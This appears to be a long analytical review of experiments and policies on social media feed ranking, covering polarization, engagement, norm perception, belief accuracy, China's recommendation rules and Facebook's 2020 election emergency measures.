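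Even so, people have begun to draw conclusions from the order. Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*, an entry in a library of design ideas, treats Uprank Bridging as a single null result and suggests that raising civil posts may not do much unless the ranker also lowers hostile ones. Stray and colleagues suggest something similar but add that the two Jigsaw rankers were not statistically distinguishable. The idea is reasonable, but the rankers differed by only 0.027, which could easily be chance.

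The experiment therefore gives limited support to Ovadya's view that bridging should be the default. Neither ranking by constructive text alone nor ranking by predicted approval from both parties significantly reduced polarization, although either might have an effect too small for this experiment to detect. Add News, which has no measure of bridging, had the largest estimated effect.

It is unclear why Add News would reduce polarization. Its designers wanted to increase knowledge of current events, but its estimated effect on news knowledge was slightly negative (−0.089) and not significant. Participants had to say which of five recent headlines were true, so the survey may have missed much of what they learned. The added stories may instead have reduced polarization by pushing partisan posts further down the feed. The team could check this using the 196 million posts and comments it recorded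 from participants' feeds, but it had not analysed their text when it announced the results. In a lecture called *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Budak (2026), who helped design the project, listed reliance on toxicity scores among its difficulties.

### Did engagement hold up?

The team's most striking claim is that polarization can fall without a loss of engagement. Stalinski's *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* had reported that a filter hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on the platforms. Stalinski and one co-author of that study also worked on the Challenge, so they had no obvious reason to expect engagement to hold steady.

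For the Challenge, the extension checked every minute whether one of the three sites was open and active. The figures below are changes in minutes per day. The last column is the paper's separate estimate for all three sites together and does not equal the sum of the other columns.

| Ranker | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | −0.06 |
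| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Add News | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.30* |
| Pooled, as published | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* | −0.19 |

The two rankers that significantly reduced polarization had almost no effect on total time, which supports the claim. But the estimates are imprecise. Both confidence intervals include a loss of about 0.35 minutes a day, or 4% of the average 8.5 minutes. Companies care about much smaller losses. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, it took note of an initial drop of 0.5%.

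The pooled figures may not represent all five rankers, because they match, to within 0.001, the supplement's separate estimates for the two Jigsaw rankers alone. The likely reason is that the statistical model compares people only with others who joined on the same date and had the same start date for altered feeds. The researchers gave most of the comparison group a start date in September, so the model had few people to compare with users of the three rankers that started in October. If this explanation is right, the published gain of 0.32 minutes on X mostly describes the Jigsaw rankers. A simple average of the five estimates for X is 0.13 minutes.

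The preregistration (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) defined active time as the total across all three platforms. On that measure, the pooled result is a loss of 0.19 minutes a day (about 11 seconds), which narrowly misses statistical significance. The abstract gives only the results for each platform, including the gain on X.

Time on its own platform also matters more to a company than the total across platforms. Facebook lost about 7% of its active time under the pooled estimate, and a gain at X would not make up for that loss to Meta. Some of X's gain may have come from Facebook, since the extension changed both sites at once. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, time on Facebook hardly fell (−0.02 minutes). If people were moving from Facebook to X, X might gain less by changing its ranking alone.

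Likes, shares and other actions also fell on Facebook and rose on X, with no significant change overall. The researchers had also planned to report engagement per post seen, but a software fault spoiled their count of posts seen on Facebook. On this evidence, a platform could probably reduce polarization slightly without a large drop in use, but it would need a much bigger test to know whether the change would cost it money.

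### Who stayed in the study

Only 3,739 people answered the January survey, about 40% as many as in the main sample. The team had hoped to recruit 15,000 people and keep up to 12,000. People with altered feeds were about as likely to answer the later surveys as the comparison group, so dropout probably did not cause the polarization result. But the people who remained were willing to keep a research extension on their computers for months for a few dollars, so they may respond to a new feed differently from other users.

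About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. This doesn't seem to have affected the polarization result, since the estimated effect was −0.026 for Democrats and −0.032 for everyone else, most of whom were Republicans or leaned Republican. Other results did differ by party, including news knowledge, which fell significantly among non-Democrats, by 0.147 standard deviations, but rose slightly among Democrats. The researchers should investigate this difference, which the overall finding of no effect on news knowledge doesn't show.

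Non-Democrats also spent 0.69 fewer minutes a day on the three platforms, while Democrats' total time hardly changed. A sample with equal numbers from each side might have shown a larger loss of engagement. But these subgroup comparisons are less reliable than the main results. For example, total time fell by 0.73 minutes a day among women and rose by about 0.32 among men, with no obvious explanation for the difference.

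Jigsaw helped fund the two rankers that use its classifiers, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper. One of those rankers produced one of the two significant reductions in polarization. The paper declares no competing interests, and the team says its donors set no conditions. Preregistration also made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards, and the paper fully reports the other Jigsaw ranker's null result. An independent replication would still be useful, but it would need a different classifier once Jigsaw closes Perspective, which supplied the scores.

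### How it compares with other treatments

Researchers have tried many ways to make people less hostile to the other party, such as showing them a video or having them talk to an opponent. A 2025 review by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood found that these treatments moved thermometer ratings by an average of 5.4 points, more than three times the Challenge's 1.5. But most were single sessions, and the reviewers doubted that the effects would last or that anyone could deliver the treatments to a whole country. A platform, by contrast, can change its ranking for every user and leave the change in place.

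The Challenge's result is closer to those of other experiments on feeds. In an experiment by Levy, people on Facebook subscribed to news sources from the other side, and polarization fell by 0.96 points. Stray and colleagues also cite the 2.1 degrees in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party, while the Challenge's 1.5 degrees measures the gap in warmth towards the two parties. If about half of the narrowing came from greater warmth towards opponents, the Challenge's comparable figure would be roughly 0.7 degrees.

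The researchers believe the effect they measured would last, because industry experience suggests users adjust to a ranking change within about three months. Some effects take longer to appear. Facebook's users, for example, became less active two years after it removed quality scores from their feeds. The published estimate combines answers from before the election with answers from January, so readers cannot tell whether the effect was growing or fading. Nobody surveyed participants after their feeds returned to normal.

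### If a whole platform changed

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted one of these rankers for everyone. Their simplest reason is that the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites with the extension running, but just over half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. For those people, the experiment may have changed less than a tenth of what they saw.

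More exposure would probably increase the effect, but perhaps not in proportion, because these rankers scored text and much of what people see on their phones is video. Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026) cites Meta's court filings, in which posts from friends and followed accounts take up only 17% of time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. Most of the rest goes to recommended videos. A ranker for today's Facebook would have to judge what people say and do in those videos, and no one has tested whether that would reduce polarization.

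The researchers also expect the benefits to spread between users, as might have happened if the toxicity filter had covered everyone. People with calmer feeds would share fewer hostile posts, which would make their friends' feeds calmer too. Related research supports this, since less polarized people like and share less polarizing content.

The researchers think incentives for politicians, journalists and other people who post for a living could matter even more. No politician would change a campaign to suit a few thousand people with a browser extension, but many would if Facebook changed its ranking for everyone. Parties told Facebook that they had become more negative after its 2018 ranking change, so some could plausibly become more constructive if a ranker rewarded constructive posts.

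But people do not always adapt to a score in the way its designers intended. A sixth of the Uprank Bridging score comes from personal stories, so a campaign could open every attack with a touching anecdote to raise its score. The experiment could not test for this, because the people writing the posts had no reason to learn what the rankers rewarded. The drawbacks might also grow along with the benefits. If altering a tenth of someone's feed made their experience slightly worse, altering all of it could lead them to leave.

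Members of the team have since helped to build a public version. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes MySky, a feed on the social network Bluesky that ranks posts by a mixture of predicted engagement and constructiveness, based on Jigsaw's classifiers. Users set the balance with a slider. MySky works on phones as well as computers, and more than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026. It can't settle the argument about incentives while most Bluesky users see other feeds, because writers still have little to gain from ranking well in this one.

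## Feeds built for representativeness and for accuracy

Anyone can build a feed for Bluesky, so researchers can run experiments there without a browser extension or the company's help. William Brady of Northwestern University and ten colleagues did so around the 2024 US presidential election to find out whether engagement ranking gives people a false picture of how others think and behave, and whether a different feed could correct it. Another team, led by Jason Burton of the University of Copenhagen, tested whether a ranking rule could make people's beliefs about the world more accurate.

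### How a few loud users distort the picture

A social norm is what people in a group commonly do or approve of. Most people judge norms by what they see rather than by looking up statistics, and on social media they see a very unrepresentative sample.

Suppose 100 people discuss politics on a platform. Ninety-five of them post once a day, and five furious partisans post 20 times each. The five write 100 of the day's 195 posts, or 51%. If engagement ranking makes each of their posts twice as likely to reach a reader, their posts fill about 68% of the reader's feed. A reader who treats the feed as a sample of people will conclude that about two in three people on the platform are furious partisans, when the true figure is one in 20.

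The error may also reinforce itself. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady said that many people keep their opinions to themselves partly because they fear attack. If moderate people go quiet for this reason, the sample of opinions becomes less representative.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky. They randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds for eight weeks, starting five or six weeks before the election.

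| Feed | How it chose posts |
|---|---|
| Chronological | Newest first, from a sample of posts across Bluesky |
| Engagement | Popular posts similar to ones the user had liked |
| "Diversified extremity" | As above, but with some political posts moved up or down |

The third feed lowered political posts that Perspective API scored as toxic or that came from "superposters", people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours. About 1% of Bluesky users post that often. The feed raised political posts that Perspective API scored as constructive, and ranked nonpolitical posts by predicted engagement alone.

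An early pilot shows how gentle such a change can be. It left out the superposter penalty and used the formula

score = (0.965 × T + 1.02 × C) ÷ (T + C) × ln(likes)

where T is the toxicity score, C is the constructiveness score and ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction is always between 0.965 and 1.02. With 100 likes, an entirely constructive post would score 4.70 and an entirely toxic one 4.44. The toxic post would need only 130 likes to draw level.

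Of the 1,834 people who opened their assigned feed, 1,475 stayed active enough to count as finishing. Dropout was highest with the chronological feed (21.8%) and lowest with the diversified one (17.2%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What people saw

Across Bluesky, nearly a quarter of posts were political and 6% were toxic. Almost 16% contained what the researchers call intergroup, moral or emotional content, such as praise for one's own party or condemnation of a wrong. The engagement feed contained more of all three kinds of post than the chronological feed.

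Political posts and moral outrage increased the most. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* puts these increases at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the 80% probably refers to outrage.

Much of the toxicity came from accounts the user did not follow. When toxicity peaked, 15.8% of the posts the feeds drew from these accounts were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from accounts the user followed.

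The diversified feed showed fewer toxic, moral and political posts than the engagement feed, both before and after the election. But although its formula rewarded constructive political posts, it showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed did. Brady and colleagues found two likely reasons. About 10% of the posts that Perspective classed as constructive also expressed moral outrage, which engagement ranking favours. And in both of these feeds, superposters' posts were more constructive on average than other people's, so lowering them removed some of the better arguments along with the abuse.

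The pilot results had not indicated this. They suggested that the diversified feed would have more than twice the engagement feed's share of constructive posts (2.0% against 0.9%), but 2.0% of a 250-post list is only five posts.

### What they believed about other people

Each week, participants estimated what share of Bluesky's posts were political, emotional or toxic, and the researchers compared these estimates with the real shares. Participants also rated, from −50 to 50, how appropriate they found posting toxic political content and how appropriate they thought other people would find it. The researchers measured how far participants misjudged the norm by comparing their guesses about others with the average of participants' own ratings.

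The figures below are differences in points between the engagement and chronological feeds. An asterisk marks statistically significant ones.

| Answer | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of posts that are political | −3.22* | −0.98 |
| Estimated share that are toxic political posts | −3.75* | −1.28 |
| How appropriate others find toxic posts | −5.19* | −4.78* |
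| How appropriate I find toxic posts | −4.15* | −4.05* |

If people simply judged by what they saw, the first two rows would be positive. Instead, people whose feeds contained more politics and toxicity thought there was less of both on Bluesky. They also thought other users were less tolerant of toxic posts than those users really were. (Brady's remark in the university's release, that they "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", has this the wrong way round.)

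Brady told Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often start fights, and that people who see the fights may conclude that the community disapproves. That could explain the third row but not the first two. Engagement users may also have assumed that other people shared their distaste, since the last row shows that they disliked toxic posts more themselves, by nearly as much as they thought others did.

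The diversified feed gave people a more accurate idea of what others found appropriate than the engagement feed did, but it did not significantly improve their estimates of how common intergroup, moral and emotional content was. So the experiment supports the idea that engagement ranking gives hostile posts too much space, but not that people then overestimate how common such posts are.

### Partisan animosity and enjoyment

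The results for partisan animosity fit the theory better. Researchers asked participants how Democrats and Republicans feel about each other, and those with the engagement feed reported more mutual dislike than those with the chronological feed, particularly after the election. This shows that the engagement feed made the parties seem more hostile. Kellogg Insight calls this overestimation, but the researchers compared the groups' answers only with each other, not with a measure of how much the parties actually dislike each other.

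*Nature* published its referees' reports and the replies from Brady and colleagues. According to one referee's summary of the results, people with the chronological feed also felt less animosity themselves. This result was exploratory; the team had removed participants' own animosity from its main outcomes after referees warned that the sample was too small. One referee cited Levy's Facebook experiment, which had 17,635 participants and found an effect of only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations.

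After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The three groups also logged in about equally often. Brady concludes that the supposed trade-off between civility and a platform's success may be overstated. The enjoyment result supports this conclusion, but the login figures are weak evidence for it because participants had to log in twice a day.

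The engagement feed did not significantly change how often people liked, shared or wrote hostile posts. But such actions were so rare that the experiment could have missed large changes. For most types of content, it could rule out only falls of more than about 50–70% and rises of more than about 100–175%.

### Is "representative" the right name?

The team originally called its design "representative diversification". The first version also reserved at least a quarter of the feed's partisan content for posts leaning towards the other party. One referee thought this feed was really "intended to be depolarizing", and noted that a truly representative feed might be the most polarizing of the three. Another said that if the goal was to represent posts, the team could pick them at random.

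Brady and colleagues dropped the quota and replied that a feed can represent either a platform's posts or its users. Their feed was meant to represent users by stopping the most prolific ones from taking up more than their share. The second referee was still not persuaded. In the pilot, the feed's toxicity was close to Bluesky's, but its share of constructive posts was 39% above Bluesky's. The engagement feed's share was about as far off, at 40% below. The team then changed the name to "diversified extremity". It rejected "depolarizing" because the feed would still carry strong opinions and real disagreement.

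The referees were right about "representative". In the experiment, the chronological feed closely matched Bluesky's mix of content, while the diversified one still had too much intergroup, moral and emotional content. The formula also didn't measure anyone's political position. The researchers assumed that frequent and toxic posters would mostly be extreme. The formula would therefore penalize a local reporter who posts hourly about the city's response to a flood, but not a courteous extremist who posts twice a day.

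"Depolarizing" describes the purpose better, but it names an effect on readers that researchers have to test. The plainest description would be an engagement feed with less toxic political content. Brady has nonetheless gone back to describing the feed in terms of representativeness, telling Kellogg Insight that his team was "not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself". That claim is hard to reconcile with a formula that scores political posts for toxicity and constructiveness.

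### Users, posts or the public?

The name matters because the possible meanings of "representative" lead to very different feeds. In the 100-person example, a feed that represents posts gives the five partisans 51% of the space, while one that represents users gives them 5%.

Making a feed representative of posts is easy, since a random sample will do it, but the people who post most will take up the most space. Making it representative of users is closer to what readers need if they treat the feed as a sample of people. This still leaves out everyone who reads and never posts, and their silence may not be random if fear of attack is one of the reasons for it.

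Neither feed would represent the public. Bluesky's users lean left, so someone who understood opinion on Bluesky perfectly would still misjudge opinion in the country. The user base also changes. When Brady and colleagues sampled 2,862 active accounts, those that had joined since September 2024 expressed more moral outrage on average than older ones (0.269 against 0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1). A feed that represented Bluesky's users would therefore have shown more outrage that autumn, even if its formula had stayed the same.

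To match the public, a platform would have to give extra weight to groups underrepresented among its users, as pollsters do, and decide which groups count. A bridging feed has a similar difficulty on a platform where one side dominates, because it needs posts or reactions from both sides. Brady and colleagues saw it as an advantage that their design works with whatever mix of users a platform has.

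### A rule for finding inconvenient facts

Knowing exactly what the public thinks would not tell people whether the public is right. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) compared ranking rules by their effect on agreement and accuracy. They published the study again in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction.

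First, 500 Americans, half recruited as liberals and half as conservatives, rated 72 short posts. Each post argued for or against one of six claims, and participants could upvote it, downvote it or pass. Three claims were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts with a right answer that nobody yet knew:

- The S&P 500 share index would close lower on July 31, 2023 than on January 31 (false).
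- July 2023 would be the hottest July on record (true).
- Joe Biden's approval rating would be above 44% at the end of that month (false).

Another 1,000 people then rated their belief in each claim from 0 to 100, read three posts about it and rated their belief again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five rules for choosing the posts.

| Rule | The three posts shown from the 12 on each claim |
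|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Most upvotes and downvotes combined |
| Personalised engagement | Most upvotes from the reader's own side |
| Bridging | Most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes |
| "Intelligence-based" | Most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own |

The last rule is the one meant to improve accuracy. It adds a post's upvotes from the other side to its passes from the reader's own side, which favors posts that the other side values and the reader's own side has neglected without rejecting. Suppose that, among the first group of raters, post A got 120 upvotes from conservatives and 90 passes from liberals, while post B got 180 upvotes from conservatives but only 20 passes from liberals, because most liberals voted it down. For a liberal reader, A scores 210 and B scores 200, so A ranks higher. Burton and colleagues hoped the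 posts favored by this rule would contain "inconvenient facts". But the rule uses no information about which posts are true, and people may also pass on a post because it is dull.

The bridging rule was a weak version of the idea because it used only the ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes. A post with 20 upvotes from each side would rank above one with 150 from liberals and 120 from conservatives. Community Notes, by contrast, requires real approval from both sides.

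### Measuring agreement and accuracy

The researchers measured agreement by the variance of people's beliefs, which is the average squared distance from the group's mean. They measured the group's error by the squared distance between its mean and the truth, which is 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Finally, they averaged the squared errors of the individuals. The three are linked:

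average individual error = group error + variance

The following examples use a group of two people and a claim that turns out to be true.

| | Beliefs | Variance | Group error | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 and 80 | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| After reading feed A | 50 and 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| After reading feed B | 60 and 100 | 400 | 400 | 800 |

A platform that rewarded agreement would choose feed A, which brings the two people into complete agreement but makes them less accurate. Feed B makes them much more accurate while leaving them as far apart as before. Burton and colleagues borrow the term "positive dissensus" for groups whose members disagree but whose average is accurate.

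### Results for the five rules

Burton and colleagues drew 10,000 groups of 100 people from the participants assigned to each ranking rule, then calculated how often a random group from one rule would do better than a random group from another. A figure of 50% means no difference between the rules. Agreement is measured on the opinion claims and accuracy on the forecasts.

| Compared with | Bridging: agreement | Intelligence-based: group accuracy | Intelligence-based: individual accuracy |
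|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Bridging produced more agreement than personalised engagement but less than every other rule, including random choice. The researchers call this partial support for bridging because they had decided in advance to use that label if bridging beat any one rival. The support is weak, though a better bridging rule might have produced more agreement.

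The intelligence-based rule did better. It produced more agreement than bridging and beat three of its four rivals on accuracy. But it lost heavily on accuracy to the fourth, plain engagement ranking, which showed everyone the posts with the most votes. Burton's statement in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* that it improved accuracy compared with "engagement-based ranking" is therefore true only of personalised engagement ranking.

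Plain engagement may have performed best by luck. It showed every participant the same three posts on each of the three forecasts, and the rule would look accurate if those nine posts happened to favour the right answers. The results varied widely from one claim to another, and three forecasts are too few to show that any rule is generally accurate.

The percentages also make the effects look larger than they are. Each rule had only about 200 participants, and the average of 100 people's beliefs varies much less than one person's belief. A rule could therefore come out ahead in most comparisons between groups even if it shifted beliefs too little to matter to any individual. For the same reason, the effect sizes Burton and colleagues report for beliefs are not comparable with those from the Facebook and X experiments.

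### The feed that felt most insightful

Participants rated the personalised engagement feed as more insightful than any other feed, by 0.30 to 0.71 standard deviations. They also gave its posts the most upvotes and the fewest downvotes. But on average, it did worse than every other feed on agreement and both kinds of accuracy.

This is probably because people find a post insightful when it supports what they already think. In the first stage, they upvoted 57% of posts that fitted their beliefs and 24% of posts that did not. The personalised feed consisted of the posts that the reader's own side had upvoted most. Posts ranked by plain engagement seemed the least civil and the most emotional, but their readers became more accurate than those who saw the intelligence-based feed.

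So asking people whether a feed was insightful is a poor way to find out whether it informed them. A platform that replaced clicks with this question might choose the personalised feed. The survey on X measured whether users wanted to see more tweets like the ones shown, which reflects their satisfaction but not their knowledge.

Lorenz-Spreen said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) that an algorithm that improves discussion in theory has little value if users leave. The experiment could not test whether people would leave the more accurate feed, because participants read 18 posts in a single sitting and had no other feed to go to.

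### Agreement on something false

Suppose 70% of a platform's users, in both parties, believe that burglary rose last year, when in fact it fell. If people approve of posts that match their beliefs, then under a bridging score that multiplies the two sides' approval, a post repeating the error gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and a post with the correct figure gets 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A feed that represented users' beliefs would give the correct figure 30% of the space, while a bridging feed might leave it out. A feed built for accuracy would put the correct figure first, though most readers would dislike it.

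If the error is partisan instead, with 90% of one party and 10% of the other believing it, both posts score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so bridging does not rank the true one higher. It favours true posts only when people on both sides recognise good evidence and approve of it even if it contradicts their views, as the builders of Community Notes hope raters will.

Bridging is less likely to promote a wrong answer on questions of value, such as whether public bathrooms should be gender-neutral, because such questions may have no correct answer. On questions of fact, a designer needs a check from outside the ratings, such as official figures, a fact-checker's verdict or the eventual outcome of a forecast. The intelligence-based rule ranks posts without such a check, but Burton and colleagues still had to wait until the end of July 2023 to find out how well it had worked.

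## Stability as a target in Chinese rules and platform emergencies

Some governments and companies want feeds to protect stability, but they mean different things by it. States usually mean public order, which may include the absence of protest as well as violence. Companies facing a tense election or an ethnic conflict mean calm until the danger passes. Some computer scientists have a third goal, that a recommender should leave people's preferences roughly as they would have been without it.

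### China's rules on recommendation

China has made public order a legal goal of ranking. Four government bodies, including the police ministry, issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on March 1, 2022. Their official purposes include national security, the public interest, citizens' rights and "the Socialist core value view", according to the translation in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

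Companies must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content that supports the social and political order. The rules define neither term, but they specify where mainstream content should appear, including front pages, trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows. A company could comply by adding points to the scores of approved posts or by having staff choose the top items. The European Union also requires its largest platforms to consider risks to civic discourse but does not tell them which values to promote.

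The same rules forbid companies from manipulating trending lists or search results to influence public opinion. In practice, officials decide whether promoting something counts as "positive energy" or manipulation.

One article encourages companies to use "content de-weighting" and similar techniques, partly to prevent or reduce disputes. This sounds harsher in English than in Chinese, where the term normally means removing duplicates. The other technique the article names is spreading similar items apart. Engineers routinely use both to make feeds less repetitive, so the article does not tell companies to demote controversial posts.

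Services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" have extra duties. They must file details of their algorithm and a self-assessment with the regulator within ten working days of launching. They must also carry out a security assessment. These duties depend on a service's power to mobilise people, whatever the purpose.

The rules also give users some protection. Companies must let people either turn off personalisation or switch off recommendations altogether, and must let them delete the tags that describe their interests. But a company may offer only the first option, and users who choose it can still see a trending list full of mainstream content. Other articles protect gig workers' pay and rest, and ban algorithms that lead users into addiction. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform, though officials can also suspend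 its updates.

### Campaigns against cocoons and pessimism

In November 2024, China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, gave companies three months to fix algorithms that trap users in "information cocoons" of content they already agree with. In *Beijing’s internet censors have a new target*, Lim (2024) reported that companies had to inspect themselves by the end of the year, and officials would check the results in January and could demand further changes by February 14. The order also covered addictive design and unrealistic delivery times for gig workers.

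Many Western critics of engagement ranking also worry about echo chambers. But a regulator that controls what people may post can make a feed more varied in topic without making it more varied in political opinion.

In September 2025 the regulator began a two-month campaign against posts that stir up hostility or spread pessimism, including claims that hard work is pointless. The campaign could cover both incitement to violence and a graduate's complaint about the job market.

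The official case for intervening is stronger when people are in danger. In June 2024, an attacker in Suzhou wounded a Japanese mother and child, and a Chinese woman died trying to protect them. Critics blamed nationalist posts, and Tencent and NetEase later cracked down on anti-Japanese content.

Researchers have better evidence about what Chinese censors delete than about what ranking pushes down. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead to collective action, even when those posts supported the government. That fits the later rules' concern with "social mobilization". But the study is old and concerns deletion, so it can't show how today's feeds rank a complaint that stays online. Lim mentions that officials have told platforms to suppress overly materialistic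 content, but doesn't say how much the platforms suppressed.

Companies have begun to disclose more. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) reports that the regulator ordered platforms to publish the rationale, aims and basic workings of their algorithms. The first group included the video apps Douyin and Kuaishou, the search company Baidu and the social platform Weibo. These descriptions may help users, but outsiders can't calculate how far an algorithm demotes a gloomy post without knowing the weights it uses.

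### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

Facebook's aim in 2020 was to get through a disputed election without violence. A team led by Samidh Chakrabarti prepared 63 "break the glass" measures, named after the glass that covers a fire alarm. The fullest account comes from an unpublished draft by staff of the January 6th Committee (2023), the congressional committee that investigated the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It gives dates for a selection of the measures, including these:

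| Measure | Introduced | Lifted | Restored after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow viral links from new or unknown websites | October 9 | December 10 | None listed |
| Stop recommending political groups | October 20 | Never | – |
| Lower probable hate speech and incitement | From October 20 | December 3 | Until January 25 |
| Lower posts containing claims of voter fraud | November 5 | November 30 | For two other claims, until January 30 |
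| Raise high-quality news and lower low-quality news | November 7 | December 10 | January 13 to February 16 |

Under the measure against hate speech and incitement, Facebook demoted posts in proportion to a classifier's estimate of the chance that they broke the rules. If the estimate was 30%, Facebook demoted the post by 30%. This affected many posts that Facebook was not sure enough about to remove, including many that broke no rule.

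Facebook had a secret quality score for each news publisher, which normally had little effect on the feed, according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020). After staff told Zuckerberg that false election stories were going viral, he agreed to give the score more weight. CNN and NPR became more visible, while the partisan pages Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less so. Some employees asked whether this "nicer news feed" could stay, but Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

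### Why Facebook lifted them

Facebook's metric for violence and incitement rose by as much as 45% in the days after the vote, then returned to its earlier level by the start of December. The company set December 8 as its target for lifting its emergency measures. Committee staff counted at least 34 that it lifted after that date. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* (2021) describes an internal spreadsheet that gave the number as up to 22.

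Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Facebook to keep its protections in place until Georgia's Senate runoff on January 5. Facebook's leaders refused because they reserved the measures for national events that might overwhelm the company's normal systems.

Meanwhile, the "Stop the Steal" movement, which falsely claimed that Donald Trump had won, organised in Facebook groups. The first group gained more than 360,000 members in less than a day before Facebook removed it. The company acted against only 43 of the 321 such groups that appeared by the end of November, because it had no rule against false claims that the election was stolen. Brian Fishman, who led its policy on dangerous organisations, told the committee that such a rule would have silenced a huge part of the political right.

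Chakrabarti proposed a group to study the problem. By his account, Rosen refused because even studying it would "create momentum and expectation for action". On December 7 Facebook's security staff thought the protests were losing momentum. Nine days later the company lifted a limit on group invitations, although 0.3% of members had sent 30% of the invitations to Stop the Steal groups. After rioters entered the Capitol on January 6, Facebook restored many of the measures it had lifted.

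People disagree about Facebook's motives. Haugen, the former employee who leaked the company's documents, said it had put growth before safety. Committee investigators writing for Just Security found that staff who wanted bold action met political resistance more often than financial resistance. There is reporting to support both accounts. Roose and colleagues reported that a model that demoted posts users considered "bad for the world" worked well but made people open Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker version. They also reported that executives had limited other tools for fear of penalising right-wing publishers, which Rosen denied.

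Facebook spokeswoman Dani Lever said the company adjusted its measures in response to signals from its platform and from law enforcement. Facebook also argued that stricter controls before January 6 would not have helped. Nobody can test that claim now, since the rioters had other ways to organise and Trump had other ways to reach them.

### Did the measures work?

Some evidence suggests that false content spread less while the measures were in force. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, studied about a billion posts that Americans had reshared. Among posts with at least 100 reshares, views of those that fact-checkers had rated false fell from about 50 million a day in July to almost none just before the election. These views jumped the day after the election, fell again in late November and rose once Facebook had lifted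 the measures.

The timing suggests an effect but can't prove one, since there was no comparison group with an ordinary feed. The decline also began months before the emergency measures. The researchers suspect Facebook made other, undocumented changes, and say Meta did not give the team's academics the further details they requested.

Between July 1 and December 1, the number of widely shared misinformation posts fell by about 90%, political posts by about 70% and all posts by about 30%. People probably didn't lose interest in politics during a fiercely contested election. If Facebook's interventions caused much of the drop in political posts, they also reduced the spread of legitimate political discussion.

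In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between November 3, 2020 and March 8, 2021. They argue that this complicates the interpretation of the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, which ran from September 24 to December 23. In that experiment, the usual feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but Facebook changed the usual feed partway through, so some of the difference may reflect temporary measures.

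The 24% drop is also hard to attribute to any one measure. Facebook's boost for high-quality news was off from December 10 to January 13 and again after February 16, yet the drop lasted into March. Other measures, or changes in the news itself, may explain part of it.

### Countries at risk of violence

Facebook had already used emergency measures late in India's 2019 election, partly because users were reporting more posts, according to internal documents reviewed by The Wire. Sissons and Isaac (2021) explained in *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* that the company reviews every six months which countries face the greatest risk. During elections and unrest in India, Myanmar and Ethiopia, it ranked posts that probably broke its rules lower while staff investigated. A post with a 50% chance of being hate speech might fall further than one with a 25%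 chance.

In Ethiopia, Facebook also lowered the ranking of posts that had passed through a chain of two or more people, according to *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (Ndegwa and Smith, 2021). This method does not depend on a post's content, so it can work in languages that classifiers handle badly.

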